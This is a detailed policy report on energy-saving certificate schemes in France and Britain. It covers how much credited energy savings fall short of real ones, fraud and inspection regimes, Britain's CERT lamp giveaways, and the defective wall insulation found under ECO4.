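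Meanwhile, the ministry is still settling the previous period. On 1 July 2026, just before the cancellation, obliged parties and delegates together held 116% of the ordinary certificates they owed and 101% of the low-income ones. But suppliers of road fuel and heating oil held only 92% of the low-income certificates they owed, while suppliers of bottled and bulk gas held 172%.

Companies without enough certificates will receive formal notices from September and have until 31 December to obtain the rest. The Ministère de la Transition écologique can impose penalties from March 2027, according to its *Réconciliation de la 5ème période* (2026). Certificates that companies buy or earn during the extra months still count towards their 2022–2025 obligation, even if they were issued in late 2026.

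The surplus of ordinary certificates carries over and will make the obligation easier to meet in the first years of the new period. But the electricity industry's association, UFE (2026), warned in May that ordinary certificates could become scarce by the end of the period, as low-income ones already had. It asked the government to match the obligation to the work realistically available. UFE's members have to buy certificates, so they would benefit from a lower target, but the low-income shortage makes the warning plausible.

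### From the state budget to energy bills

Since July 2025, certificates have funded much of the support for electric cars that used to come from the state budget. Midy, who reports on energy spending for the National Assembly's finance committee, estimates that a total of 4 billion euros in energy-related support was moved off the budget in 2025 and 2026.

The car subsidy works through a large bonus. An order of July 2026 multiplies the standard credit by 15 for middle-income households that drive more than 12,000 kilometres a year, if the car meets limits on price, weight and environmental impact. The multiplier is 20 if both the car and its battery come from the European Economic Area. At that level, only one certificate in 20 represents an estimated energy saving, and five of the other 19 are given for the place of manufacture. By the end of June 2026, buyers had ordered 140,494 cars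 under the wider bonus scheme, which began a year earlier, accounting for 65.6 TWhc of bonus.

Home renovation is moving the same way. Most single jobs, such as insulating a wall or a roof, can now be subsidised only through certificates, according to Batiweb's *MaPrimeRénov' : l'Anah verra sa dotation baisser de 200 M€ en 2027*. Under the budget bill, certificate funding for renovation would grow from 3.4 billion euros in 2026 to 5.3 billion in 2027, according to figures from the campaign group Collectif Rénovons in Batiweb's *Le Collectif Rénovons dénonce une rénovation énergétique à deux vitesses*. The group objects that households pay almost 70% of the cost through their energy use, whatever their income, and that rural drivers pay especially heavily.

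Under the coefficients, each litre of fuel above the threshold requires 8.7 kWh cumac of ordinary certificates and 3.2 of low-income ones. At the spot prices of autumn 2025, these cost about 13 cents, or between 15 and 16 cents with value-added tax at 20%. Lautier, in *Prime voiture électrique jusqu'à 6 200 euros*, says fuel prices would fall by a similar amount, 15 cents, without the scheme.

Several presidential candidates proposed abolishing or suspending the certificates in autumn 2026, when diesel cost almost 2.40 euros a litre. Five car industry organisations replied on 30 September that the government should first find another way to fund electric cars, according to Le Journal de l'Automobile's *La filière automobile française s'inquiète d'une possible suppression des CEE* (2026). The certificates fund a subsidy of between 3,600 and 6,200 euros per electric car, so ending the scheme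 would make fuel cheaper but electric cars more expensive.

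## France: measured savings and fraud

French certificates record the expected savings listed for a job on a standard sheet, and nobody routinely checks energy use afterwards. The Cour des comptes' *Les certificats d'économies d'énergie* (2024), a report by France's national audit court, estimates that at most a third of the certificates issued in 2022 and 2023 represented energy savings that the scheme had caused. Very little of that estimate is based on metered energy use. The studies that used real consumption are older, and they also found savings well below the credited amounts.

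### Evidence from energy bills

One early test compared the bills of 5,500 customers of the supplier GDF Suez before and after work on their homes that certificates helped pay for. Glachant, Kahn and Lévêque (2020), in *Une analyse économique et économétrique du dispositif des Certificats d'Economies d'Energie*, report that these customers saved between 15% and 64% of the credited amount, depending on which of four sheets applied. Without a group of similar homes that had no work done, this kind of comparison also includes the effect of anything else that changed the bills, such as a child leaving home.

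The GDF Suez figures appeared in *Les certificats d'économies d'énergie* (2014), an evaluation by three state inspectorates (CGEDD, CGEiet and IGF). The inspectors estimated the effect at 0 to 50% of what had been expected. They declined to give a most likely value because two sources of energy data conflicted and economists had not agreed on how strongly energy use responds to prices and incomes.

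Glachant and his co-authors, economists at Mines Paris, had better data for their own estimate. A survey firm had questioned roughly 7,000 French households a year from 2000 to 2013, following the same households over time. The economists related each household's energy bill to the total it had invested in renovation by the previous year. Households that had not renovated showed how bills changed without renovation, and tracking each household over time removed the effect of constant differences between households, such as the size of the house. The economists also used instrumental variables, a technique for cases where something unobserved may affect both the decision to renovate and the bill.

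An average renovation costs 11,750 euros and cuts a household's bill by an estimated 12%, or about 160 euros a year. At that rate, it would take 73 years to recover the cost. Emissions fall by more, about 22%, partly because households that heat with oil renovate more than others and some of them switch fuel. For each 1,000 euros invested, the bill falls by about 12 euros a year, compared with the 13 euros predicted by the sheet for double glazing, one of the least generous sheets.

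These results cover renovation in general, including work that earned no certificates. The economists also used the certificate sheets to raise their estimate by about 40%, to reflect the kinds of work households do now. If the sheets are wrong about which jobs save most, the adjustment is wrong too. UFE and the supplier EDF paid for the study. Both had an interest in the scheme, but lower credits would make suppliers' obligations harder to meet, so the finding may not have suited them.

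The figures that French officials use most come from a 2019 evaluation by ADEME, the state agency for energy and the environment. According to the Cour des comptes, ADEME surveyed 362 beneficiaries: 300 in housing, 52 in industry and only ten in public services. ADEME concluded that the credited savings were 27% too high. Sheets that overstated savings accounted for 23 percentage points of this, missing work for two and poor work for two. Glachant and colleagues say the 23% is based on a few hundred bills, while the Cour says it is based on questionnaires. The economists complained in 2020 that ADEME's report was not public, which made the figure hard to check.

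CLER (2023), an energy NGO, cites the same evaluation as finding that, in the obligation period that began in 2015, real savings due to the scheme were less than half of those credited.

### What each study can detect

Actual savings can fall short of the credit for several reasons, and a study of bills cannot easily separate them. If a household's gas use barely falls, the sheet may have overestimated the savings, the installer may have left gaps, or the family may have turned up the heating.

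| Evidence | Overstated sheet | Poor work | Extra warmth | Would have happened anyway | Work never done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDF Suez bills | Combined | Combined | Combined | No | Combined |
| Household panel, 2000–2013 | Combined | Combined | Combined | No | No |
| ADEME survey | Separate | Separate | Unclear | Separate | Separate |
| Cour's comparison of calculations | Separate | No | No | No | No |
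| Site inspections | No | Separate | No | No | Separate |

"Combined" means that the cause lowers the measured saving by an amount that can't be determined from the study. The ministry records bonuses when it issues the certificates, so no study is needed to measure them.

### Sheets that credit too much

The Cour tested the sheets for housing by comparing them with the national observatory of energy renovation's own estimates. The table gives the yearly savings from home renovations around 2020.

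| Work | Certificate sheets (TWh a year) | Observatory (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Roofs and lofts | 3.40 | 1.19 |
| Walls | 1.93 | 0.78 |
| Floors | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| Heat pumps | 0.70 | 1.88 |
| Other heating | 3.71 | 1.64 |
| All work, including windows, hot water and ventilation | 11.94 | 6.20 |

Overall, the savings credited under the sheets were almost twice the observatory's figure. But the observatory's figures are calculations too, so the comparison can't show which set is closer to metered savings. The two sets also may not cover exactly the same jobs, because the observatory counted work finished in 2020, while the Cour averaged the certificates issued in 2020 and 2021 to allow for filing delays.

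Heat pumps, by contrast, save more energy than the scheme credits. Some of the difference may arise because the scheme counts savings in primary energy when a household changes fuel, which lowers the credit for replacing a gas boiler with an electric heat pump.

The unevenness is itself a problem because, as Glachant and colleagues point out, companies will favour the jobs whose sheets overstate savings most, even when other jobs save energy more cheaply. On the observatory's figures, floor insulation earned three and a half times too much credit.

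Industry had a similar problem with a sheet for recovering waste heat from refrigeration equipment, which produced 9% of the certificates issued in 2022 and 2023. A 2020 study by the consultancy ENEA and ATEE, quoted by the Cour, found that factories usually wanted to replace an ageing refrigeration unit and comply with rules on refrigerant gases. Heat recovery came with the new unit, and in 2019 certificates probably paid the full cost of most heat-recovery systems. The sheet therefore overstated the saving, and its certificates paid for some equipment changes that would have happened anyway.

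### Warmth, windfalls and shared credit

No one has measured how much of the certified savings French households take as extra warmth. The Cour relies partly on a British study in which the fall in gas use faded within one to four years. It also cites research by the Conseil d'analyse économique, which advises the prime minister. The Conseil used the bank records of 180,000 French households to compare spending on gas and electricity with income, floor area and the home's energy rating, and found that occupants adjust their consumption after a renovation. Small trials in the south of France suggest that regular advice can prevent the rebound in energy use. This is in tension with the Cour's recommendation to stop issuing certificates for advice and training programmes, although the state could fund the advice another way.

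ADEME's online survey still provides the best estimate of the windfall share, meaning the share of work that would have happened anyway. Half of the households said they would not have done the work without the certificates, as did 57% of service-sector respondents and 70% of industrial ones. ADEME put the windfall share at only about 30% for households and 10% for professional clients, or 20% overall, because many who would have gone ahead anyway did larger or better work thanks to the money. Respondents were describing a choice they never faced, so the 20% is a rough guess. The Cour used that figure because it found nothing newer.

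Many households also receive other subsidies for the same job, so the same saving can be counted under each scheme. In 2017 DGEC attributed 20% of the saving to certificates when a household also received a tax credit, 80% for other work in homes and 100% for work elsewhere. According to the Cour, the state inspectorates' 2020 evaluation used three scenarios, with overall shares of 20%, 45% and 100%. Changing the share changes how much of the saving is credited to certificates, but not how much energy is saved.

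Bonuses would be easier to defend if they led to more work, but it is unclear whether they did. Glachant and colleagues found that heating and insulation projects grew by 26% and 33% between 2018 and 2019, after large bonuses began. But other projects also increased as the end of the obligation period approached, so the share of subsidised work going to heating and insulation hardly changed. ENEA and ATEE concluded that bonuses had greatly increased the number of projects for which households paid only one euro. These findings could both be true if one-euro offers replaced projects that households would otherwise have helped to pay for.

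### From 100 certificates to about 30

The Cour started with the 1,516 TWhc of certificates issued in 2022 and 2023 and made deductions one at a time. The table scales the Cour's figures to 100 units and adds two steps.

| After removing | Units left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0 | Certificates issued |
| Funding programmes | 94.7 | Ministry's records |
| Bonuses | 59.7 | Ministry's records |
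| Overstated sheets | 42.6 | Cour's comparison for homes; credits from four industrial sheets halved |
| Cancelled certificates | 41.6 | Cour's allowance of 1% |
| Work that would have happened anyway | 33.3 | ADEME's 20% |
| Poor work | 32.6 | Assumption: ADEME's 2% still holds |
| Extra warmth | 29.4 | Assumption: half of the remaining savings are in homes, which take a fifth as warmth |

More than half of the total loss comes from bonuses and programmes, where the government knowingly issued certificates without a matching saving. The sheets account for the next largest loss. Using ADEME's 23% for the sheets instead of the Cour's correction would leave 36 units after the windfall step rather than 33, so the result doesn't depend much on the observatory's figures.

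The allowance for poor work could be far too low. If a third of jobs are faulty, as inspections suggest, and each faulty job loses half its saving, the final figure would be 25. If certificates also had to share credit with other subsidies, the inspectorates' middle scenario would leave only 15 of the Cour's 33 units.

Certificates cost about 7.40 euros per MWh cumac in those years, and the scheme cost around 6 billion euros a year. If the scheme caused a third of the certified savings, each MWh cumac it saved cost about 22 euros.

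### The ministry's figures and its reply

In its reports to the European Union, which leave out bonuses, the ministry said that work supported from 2014 to 2020 had cut final energy use in 2020 by 106 TWh, or 6.5% of national consumption. After correcting for sheets that overstated savings and for cancelled certificates, the Cour put the figure at 73.5 TWh, about 30% lower. That figure does not deduct windfalls.

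The Cour adds that the scheme has had no visible effect on national energy trends. This is weak evidence against the scheme, because even by the ministry's figure each year of work saves less than 1% of consumption, and the decline of heavy industry could easily hide an effect of that size.

DGEC responded mainly by revising the sheets. By 2024 it had cut credits from their original levels by 70% for floor insulation, 50% for wall insulation and heat pumps, and 15% for loft insulation. Sheets created or amended since 2022 lapse if nobody revises them within five years. Most of the certificates in the Cour's calculation came from jobs begun before 2022, so its correction probably overstates the problem for newer certificates. But independent engineers had not reassessed every sheet, and the companies that help to draft the sheets have little reason to propose lower credits.

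In 2023 the government also consulted on an obligation based on results. Gas and electricity suppliers would have had to cut deliveries to their own customers by a set percentage each year, after adjusting for weather and for customers gained or lost. But suppliers often pay for work in the homes of people who buy energy from someone else, so the effect would not show up in their own sales. The Cour also warned that paying households only after the savings appeared would weaken the incentive, and that reclaiming money from them would lead to lawsuits. It preferred to keep the sheets and correct them against real consumption. The decree for 2026 to 2030 kept the existing type of obligation.

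The data for such a correction may become available. The ministry's statistical service holds gas and electricity readings for a panel of a million households, with and without renovations, and the Cour expected results in the first half of 2024. In December 2025 DGEC said it planned to consult on collecting the meter number for every subsidised job at a fixed site. The PRODICEE evaluation programme, led by ADEME with eight partner bodies, was due to start in early 2026.

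### Faulty work and invented work

A failed inspection doesn't prove fraud. A careless installer may lay insulation too thinly or leave a date off a form. Fraud requires deliberate deception, such as billing for a heat pump that was never installed. Inspectors can see a fault, such as an overstated floor area, but often can't tell whether it was intentional.

The ministry's certificate office, the PNCEE, orders its own inspections after companies apply. The Cour gives these failure rates:

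| Inspections | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Insulation, random | 1 in 4, counting only technical faults |
| Insulation, targeted at suspect jobs | 1 in 2 |
| Heat pumps, random | 1 in 3 |
| Heat pumps, targeted at suspect jobs | 60%, with no work found in 11% of cases |
| All site inspections, 2022 | about 1 in 3 |

In 2022 the office ordered 11,700 inspections but received only 6,400 reports, because inspectors could not contact or locate some beneficiaries. Of the jobs they inspected, 2,244 failed. The true failure rate is between 19% and 64%, depending on how many of the uninspected jobs would have failed. A beneficiary who can't be found may have moved, or may never have existed, as in the Italian cases.

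Companies must also have their work inspected before they apply. Among the suppliers that the Cour sampled, between 8.7% and 39.4% of checked household jobs failed, compared with at most 0.6% of jobs for businesses, local authorities and social landlords. In at most 1.8% of the checked files, inspectors found that no work had been done. Faulty or badly documented work therefore seems far more common than invented work, at least among these suppliers. Households know less about the job than the installer, and a customer who has paid one euro has little reason to complain about quality.

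In some frauds the work may be real but the energy use reported from before it is false. Since 2021 a large bonus had rewarded the complete renovation of a house, with the credit depending on energy use before and after. The Cour found that, according to the applications, 45% of the homes had used over 50% more energy before the work than the threshold for the worst energy rating. The average claimed improvement was 91%. The first checks confirmed that some applicants had exaggerated their earlier consumption. Applications for 83 TWhc, worth about 600 million euros, were awaiting a decision, and the office had suspended a large part of them.

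Companies also received certificates for car-sharing, worth 280 to 290 euros for each new car-sharer, but had to pay that person only 100 euros. DGEC had told its minister that the credits did not match how people shared cars. After many reports of fraud, the government ended the bonus for long journeys but kept the one for short journeys.

Other methods include backdated contracts, false quality labels and company names that sound like public bodies. Many of the firms that households complain about last less than two years and go into liquidation once an investigation starts. The official quality label offers limited protection. Of the renovation firms where the consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, found problems in 2022, 53% held the label.

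Nobody has a reliable total for the money lost. The DGCCRF put improper gains in energy renovation at 92 million euros for 2021, but it counted only firms it had inspected and only some of their practices. The figure also includes gains unrelated to certificates.

### Penalties and failed delegates

From 2015 to early 2024 the authorities withdrew 1.66% of certificates by volume and fined suppliers and delegates 17.9 million euros. Fines do little to deter someone who plans to close the company anyway, and the authorities will probably never collect about 14 million euros of the total because the companies sold their certificates and then ceased trading.

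A delegate can disappear in the same way, and its obligation then returns to the supplier. If a delegate that owed 1 TWh cumac collapsed with no certificates, the supplier would have to spend about 8.5 million euros to replace them at 8.49 euros per MWh cumac, even if it had already paid the delegate. Returning the obligation to the supplier protects the national target, but it does not cancel certificates that the delegate obtained by fraud and sold to others before it collapsed.

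### Independent inspectors and the law of 2025

A 2019 law and a 2021 order made it compulsory in France to have common types of work inspected before applying for certificates. The applicant hires the inspection body, which must be officially accredited. An inspector who rejects too many jobs may therefore lose a customer.

The government has tightened these arrangements in stages. Since April 2025 inspectors have had to send their reports to the beneficiaries, who can learn from them if their new insulation is faulty. In December DGEC proposed a draft order that would forbid any ownership link between the inspection body and the applicant or its agent. It would also make a body that lost its accreditation wait six months before reapplying. The applicant would still choose the inspector.

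Parliament passed a law against fraud in all public subsidies on 30 June 2025. It lets the PNCEE open an investigation as soon as a company applies, before any certificates exist, and that investigation can lead to penalties. It also raises the maximum fine as a share of turnover and allows the office to name companies involved in fraud and to refuse or close suspicious accounts. When the office finds a problem, it can order the company to recheck similar jobs from the previous 24 months. Some of these powers still needed decrees in December 2025.

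The office now runs automated checks on every application and compares some of them with tax or vehicle records. In 2025 it rejected applications for more than 28 TWhc, worth about 200 million euros. Since 2016, applications for over 120 TWhc have been rejected or withdrawn. The office therefore stops many bad claims before it issues certificates, but these figures can't show whether fraud is falling, because rejections also rise when more people cheat.

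A better test would be the failure rate in random inspections, measured the same way each year. The closest published figures come from targeted inspections of insulation, where the failure rate fell from 66% for work begun in 2017 and 2018 to about half for work begun in 2020. That drop came before the new law and may partly reflect changes in which jobs the office chose to inspect.

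## Britain: deemed scores and limited trading

Like France, Britain credited fixed savings for each type of job, but it never turned these savings into certificates. Energy suppliers reported the work they had paid for, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, decided at the end of each period how much of it counted. Suppliers therefore had little to trade, but Ofgem could reduce the credit for doubtful savings without having to recover money from buyers.

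### From kilowatt-hours to pounds

The first obligation began in England and Wales in 1994 and in Scotland a year later. It applied to the 14 companies that supplied electricity to the public after privatisation. The table uses figures from ENSPOL, which converted each phase's target into a yearly amount of energy, counted over the whole life of the measures.

| Phase | Years | Unit of the target | Yearly target (TWh over lifetime) | Yearly spending (million pounds) |
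|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Efficiency Standards of Performance 1 | 1994–1998 | Energy | 1.5 | 25 |
| Energy Efficiency Standards of Performance 2 | 1998–2000 | Energy | 1.4 | 24 |
| Energy Efficiency Standards of Performance 3 | 2000–2002 | Energy | 5.5 | 55 |
| Energy Efficiency Commitment 1 (EEC1) | 2002–2005 | Energy | 21 | 167 |
| Energy Efficiency Commitment 2 (EEC2) | 2005–2008 | Energy, weighted by carbon | 43 | 400 |
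| Carbon Emissions Reduction Target (CERT) | 2008–2012 | Carbon dioxide | about 104 | 911 |
| Community Energy Saving Programme (CESP) | 2009–2012 | Carbon dioxide | about 15 | 234 |
| Energy Company Obligation (ECO), original design | from 2013 | Carbon dioxide and bill savings | about 30 | 1,300 expected |

The switch from energy to carbon targets in 2008 was a smaller change than it sounds, because EEC2 already weighted each kilowatt-hour by the carbon content of the fuel. The end of discounting probably mattered more. Giraudet and Finon (2010) explain in *On the Road to a Unified Market for Energy Efficiency* that the EEC phases gave less credit for savings in later years. CERT counted every tonne in full, on the assumption that avoided carbon dioxide emissions are avoided permanently. At the French discount rate of 4%, a saving that lasts 30 years earns 2.1 times as much credit as the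 same yearly saving lasting ten. Without discounting it earns three times as much, so the change should have made insulation more attractive relative to shorter-lived products such as lamps.

Suppliers nevertheless relied heavily on lamps at first. Lighting provided 38% of the savings in CERT's first year, based on the yearly shares in Ofgem's *The final report of the Carbon Emissions Reduction Target (CERT) 2008-2012* (2013). Over the whole scheme it provided 17%, compared with 66% for insulation, 8% for heating and 6% for appliances. The government ordered much of this shift. When it extended CERT to the end of 2012, it removed most lamps from the scheme and required suppliers to meet 68% of the increase in the target with professionally installed insulation, according to the UK government's *Paving the way for a Green Deal*.

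CESP shows how much such rules mattered. It ran alongside CERT and also counted carbon, but its rules favoured solid walls, which are expensive to insulate, and discouraged work on lofts and cavity walls. External insulation of solid walls provided 49% of its savings. Under CERT, by contrast, suppliers insulated 2.6 million cavity walls and 3.9 million lofts but only about 50,000 solid walls. Saving a tonne of carbon dioxide cost the companies about £33 under CESP and £13 under CERT.

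CERT also had bonuses. The energy department's *Amendments to the Carbon Emissions Reduction Target* (DECC, 2009) proposed raising the target by 20%, from 154 to 185 million tonnes, while giving 50% more credit for topping up loft insulation, or double credit if the household was poor or elderly. It acknowledged that these bonuses would make the real increase in savings smaller than 20%. Innovative products already earned a 50% bonus. By the end of CERT they accounted for 9.6% of the final target before the bonus, which would therefore have been worth about 5% of the target, a far smaller share than bonuses have had in France.

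ECO replaced both schemes in 2013 and split the obligation into three targets. Under the targets as revised in 2014, suppliers had until March 2015 to save 14.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, mainly through insulation, and another 6.8 million in poor and rural areas. They also had to cut the lifetime heating costs of low-income and vulnerable households by £4.2 billion. Only insulation and connections to district heating counted toward the carbon targets, while new and repaired boilers also counted toward the heating-cost target. A target in pounds gives more credit for each kilowatt-hour saved where the fuel is expensive. But the targets also differed in the measures they allowed, so suppliers' choices of work can't be attributed to the unit alone.

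The 2014 revision also cut the first carbon target by a third and let insulation of ordinary lofts and cavity walls count towards it, after suppliers lobbied about costs. ECO4, the fourth phase, began in 2022 and has only a bill-savings target.

### 305 million lamps

Under CERT, suppliers posted free compact fluorescent lamps to customers, gave them away through social landlords and newspapers, and subsidised their sale in shops. By the end of the scheme they had delivered just under 305 million lighting products, nearly all of them compact fluorescents, or almost 12 for each of Britain's roughly 26 million households. Ofgem credited these products with saving 51.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 168 kilograms per lamp over its life.

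Ofgem (2009) told companies wanting to distribute more lamps that the credit was based on the assumption that each lamp replaced an old-fashioned bulb in a heavily used fitting, such as one in a living room or corridor. A household's twelfth lamp is unlikely to end up in such a fitting. Ofgem also accepted that some homes had received several packs because different suppliers ran their own schemes.

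An Energy Saving Trust survey from July 2009 found that the average home had six unused low-energy lamps in drawers and cupboards, Webster (2010) reported in The Times. If that was right, households had about 157 million unused lamps. Suppliers had given away or subsidised more than 180 million in 18 months, though some of the unused lamps may have come from earlier schemes or ordinary purchases. According to Webster, suppliers kept sending lamps because insulating homes, though much more effective, cost up to seven times as much. The supplier npower posted a large batch in December 2009, just before the law changed.

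From 1 January 2010, *The Electricity and Gas (Carbon Emissions Reduction) (Amendment) Order 2009* (2009) allowed new lamp schemes only if people bought the lamps through a retail outlet. Shops had sold about 55% of the lamps that suppliers reported for the previous three months, according to Ofgem (2010), so the new rule excluded a little under half of the trade. Between April and June 2010 suppliers added about 11 million lamps, which Ofgem (2010) called the smallest quarterly increase since CERT began.

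Ofgem limited shop promotions to three lamps per offer, because people who buy more are less likely to install them all. A retailer and a supplier wanted it to stop "virtual giveaways", such as ten bulbs for a penny, but Ofgem replied that it could not issue guidance on prices. Ofgem did not require checks on whether people installed the lamps they bought, because it assumed that anyone who chose to buy one would use it.

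Ofgem dropped that assumption in December 2010 in a letter to suppliers, *CERT* (2010). The energy minister, Greg Barker, had complained to Parliament that June about "cupboards full of light bulbs" that saved no energy. Ofgem told suppliers to survey buyers for January to March 2011, the last three months in which lamps could count.

Suppliers objected that Ofgem was changing the rules retrospectively. Ofgem replied in *CERT* (February 2011) that the figure it gave when approving a scheme was only an estimate. By law, it determined the saving after suppliers had reported the completed work. It also rejected their offer of sales data, which could not show whether anybody had installed the lamps.

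The suppliers' survey, carried out by the polling firm ICM, found that buyers had installed 75.2% of the lamps by the end of March. Ofgem had first wanted to count only lamps already installed, but its lawyers advised it to include those that people would install before CERT ended in December 2012. In November, Ofgem's *CERT* (2011) therefore added 2.8% for lamps that buyers expected to install within a year and 11.0% for lamps they were keeping until the next bulb broke. The second addition was Ofgem's own estimate of how many bulbs would break in time. The total came to 89%. No supplier challenged it, and Ofgem's final letter on the matter, McBurney's *CERT* (2011), confirmed that suppliers would lose credit for the other 11%.

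The correction applied only to lamps sold in shops during those three months. In CERT's last year, when suppliers made the adjustment, the lighting total fell by about 0.6 million tonnes, or roughly 1%. An 11% deduction for all lamps would have removed 5.6 million tonnes, reducing the companies' combined savings from 296.9 million tonnes to about 291 million, below the target of 293 million. People had had more time to install lamps from earlier years, but they probably left more of the free ones unused. The survey also did not correct for lamps that people installed in rooms they seldom lit.

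Suppliers also distributed another cheap product, nearly 10 million shower regulators, which reduce the flow of hot water. Most went free to people who asked for them. This time Ofgem had set a limit of 11 million, based on the number of suitable showers in the country.

### Why suppliers seldom traded

A supplier could transfer completed measures to another only after meeting its own target and with Ofgem's approval. Giraudet and Finon describe trade between obliged companies as negligible, and their later review, *European experiences with white certificate obligations* (2014), again found very little trading.

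Timing was one obstacle to trading under CERT. Suppliers submitted their final figures on 31 January 2013, a month after the deadline, and Ofgem then checked them. Until the checks were done, neither party to a trade could be certain how large the seller's surplus was or whether the measures transferred would count in full. In France, a supplier knows what it is selling because the ministry has already credited the certificates to its account.

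When CERT ended, British Gas and SSE had missed their targets. The six suppliers together had saved more than the scheme required, so the other four must have had more than enough surplus to cover both shortfalls. In an open market, British Gas and SSE could have tried to buy the missing tonnes before the deadline. SSE did submit more data that might have changed its result, but too late for Ofgem to consider. British Gas later installed enough measures to make up its shortfalls under CERT and CESP, and Ofgem ordered it to pay £11.1 million for missing the deadlines. SSE paid £1.75 million.

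Suppliers with a surplus could carry it forward into ECO, so those that expected another obligation had little reason to sell to a competitor. Suppliers had also carried over a surplus at the start of CERT, when measures left over from EEC2 covered 37.8 million tonnes, a quarter of the original target.

British suppliers may also have had little to gain from trade. They met their targets largely by paying installers, manufacturers, shops and social landlords, most of which could work for any supplier. A supplier that can hire its rival's contractor can save energy at much the same cost, so it has no reason to buy savings from the rival. Competition between these contractors could deliver much of the cost reduction that economists expect from trading certificates. Giraudet and Finon likewise found that the schemes' flexibility mainly supported contracts between suppliers and installers.

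ECO made part of this contracting more open. On its brokerage platform, installers and other providers offered packages of future work in regular auctions, and suppliers bid for them. Between the start of ECO and about 2014, suppliers signed contracts worth £402 million this way. That was less than a third of the £1.3 billion a year that the government had originally expected ECO to cost, so most of the work probably still went through private contracts. After a supplier won an auction, Ofgem still had to approve the finished measures before they counted.

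### How a calculation became a score

Under ECO's early rules, a score began with the Standard Assessment Procedure, the government's method for calculating a home's energy use. The supplier calculated the yearly saving for the home, reduced it by a percentage called the in-use factor and multiplied the result by the measure's official lifetime:

score = calculated yearly saving × (1 − in-use factor) × lifetime

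For cavity wall insulation the in-use factor was 35% and the lifetime 42 years. If the calculation gave a saving of 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, an invented figure, the score would be:

0.5 × 0.65 × 42 = 13.65 tonnes

ECO4 bases the score on a home's energy rating before and after the work. Those ratings come from a standard calculation, so the score doesn't measure what the household saves.

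The in-use factor brings calculated savings closer to those measured in monitored homes. It allows for underperforming products, poor installation, badly set controls and households that use part of the saving to keep their homes warmer. The factors ranged from 10% for district heating to 35% for cavity walls, and the government reviewed them periodically. Similar deductions would probably have made France's insulation credits more accurate.

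But each factor is an average, so it gives no installer a reason to do better work. If installers in general become more careless than those who worked on the monitored homes, scores stay too high until the next review.

The factor also does not account for work that would have happened anyway. The government excluded some measures that many people would have paid for themselves, such as double glazing in most cases. It also lowered its estimate of the programme's total savings, but that adjustment does not reduce the score for an individual job.

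A fixed percentage also cannot account for savings that shrink over time. In the British study cited by France's Cour des comptes, the fall in gas use lasted four years at most. If the insulated wall saved the full 0.325 tonnes a year for four years and nothing after that, it would save 1.3 tonnes in all, a tenth of its score. The insulation might still be working, with the family now heating more rooms or keeping them warmer. That would benefit the family, but it would not be the carbon saving the supplier had claimed.

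Early evaluations of the British scheme could not determine the size of this gap. Giraudet and Finon's 2014 review found that existing studies of the British, French and Italian schemes put the benefits well above the costs. But those studies took the savings from the official calculations, and nobody had yet done an econometric analysis of any of the three schemes.

Routine inspections checked the installation and not the household's energy use, so they did not show how much energy a measure saved. Under CERT, independent inspectors had to visit at least 5% of professionally installed measures, and 10.9% of the insulation jobs they checked failed. For cavity walls, one of the most common faults was a missing guarantee, which is weak evidence of how much heat the wall loses. Suppliers had to correct the faults inspectors found.

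## Britain: defective insulation under ECO4

Between 2022 and mid-January 2025, British energy suppliers paid for external wall insulation on about 23,000 homes under ECO4 and a smaller scheme that ran alongside it, the Great British Insulation Scheme (GBIS). The government believes 98% of those homes have major faults, according to *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. GBIS was also an obligation on suppliers but was open to more households. By March 2025 the two schemes had upgraded 304,500 homes at a cost of £4.2 billion, which suppliers recover through energy bills.

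### What the auditors found

Installers insulate a wall from outside by fixing boards to it, or from inside by lining it. The table gives the worst fault in each home, with the estimated number of homes in brackets.

| Worst fault | External insulation | Internal insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate health and safety risk | 6% (900 to 2,000) | 2% (300 to 1,400) |
| Other major fault | 92% (20,700 to 21,900) | 27% (8,300 to 11,600) |
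| Minor fault that may affect performance over time | 1% (up to 600) | 35% (11,200 to 14,700) |
| None | 1% (up to 400) | 35% (11,200 to 14,700) |
| All major faults, including immediate risks | 98% (22,000 to 23,000) | 29% (9,000 to 13,000) |

Major faults include roof edges that installers have not extended over the thicker wall, which lets rain in behind the insulation, and poor ventilation, which leads to condensation and mould. The immediate dangers included exposed live cables and boiler flues too close to windows. Surveyors at first recorded such dangers in 10% of the homes with external insulation, but the figure fell to 6% after installers produced documents showing that some of the work complied.

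Ofgem commissioned the audits in spring 2025. It drew a separate random sample of previously unaudited homes for each kind of insulation. Chartered surveyors inspected 378 homes with external insulation and 380 with internal insulation. They tried to reach each household up to six times before moving to the next on a random list, according to DESNZ's *Solid wall insulation installed under ECO4 and GBIS* (2025), the energy department's own account.

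To estimate the totals, the National Audit Office applied the failure rates to every home insulated before 16 January 2025. For external insulation, 98% of 23,269 homes is about 22,800. If the sampled homes resemble the rest, the true rate should be 96% to 99% for external insulation and 25% to 34% for internal. The estimate leaves out later work because DESNZ tightened the rules in 2025 and expects fewer faults in work done since, though it has not measured the new rate.

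The sampled homes may not resemble the rest. Auditors tried to contact 3,798 households and reached 1,186, of which 428 refused an inspection. People who suspect a problem are probably more willing to let a surveyor in. But if refusals were equally common for both kinds of insulation, the failure rate for external insulation among the households reached would still be about 63% even if the walls of every household that refused had no defects.

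Certification bodies, the firms that approve installers, had found major faults in only about half of their 4,703 audits of external insulation. The difference may have arisen partly because the certification bodies looked at the insulation itself, while the surveyors also considered its effect on the rest of the house.

A major fault means the work breaks the official standard in a way that will affect the insulation's performance. The home isn't necessarily damp yet, and nobody has measured how much the faults have reduced energy savings. After MPs criticised the scheme in January 2026, a DESNZ spokesperson denied that there were "widespread health and safety risks" and said most of the homes might just be less energy efficient than they should be, according to Inside Housing's *Victims of faulty insulation installed through government schemes*. The denial is fair for immediate dangers,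 but DESNZ itself defines a major fault as one that may put the occupants' health at risk over time.

### How other work compared

External and internal wall insulation made up only about 8% of the measures installed under the two schemes. DESNZ argues that the rest, such as heat pumps, solar panels and cavity wall insulation, did not fail in the same way. Surveyors also checked 910 other measures in the sampled homes and found major faults affecting performance in 212 (23%) and immediate dangers in six (1%). The rate of major faults was far lower than the 98% for external walls, but not much lower than the rate for internal walls. The National Audit Office warns against applying these figures to the whole scheme, because all the homes surveyed also had wall insulation.

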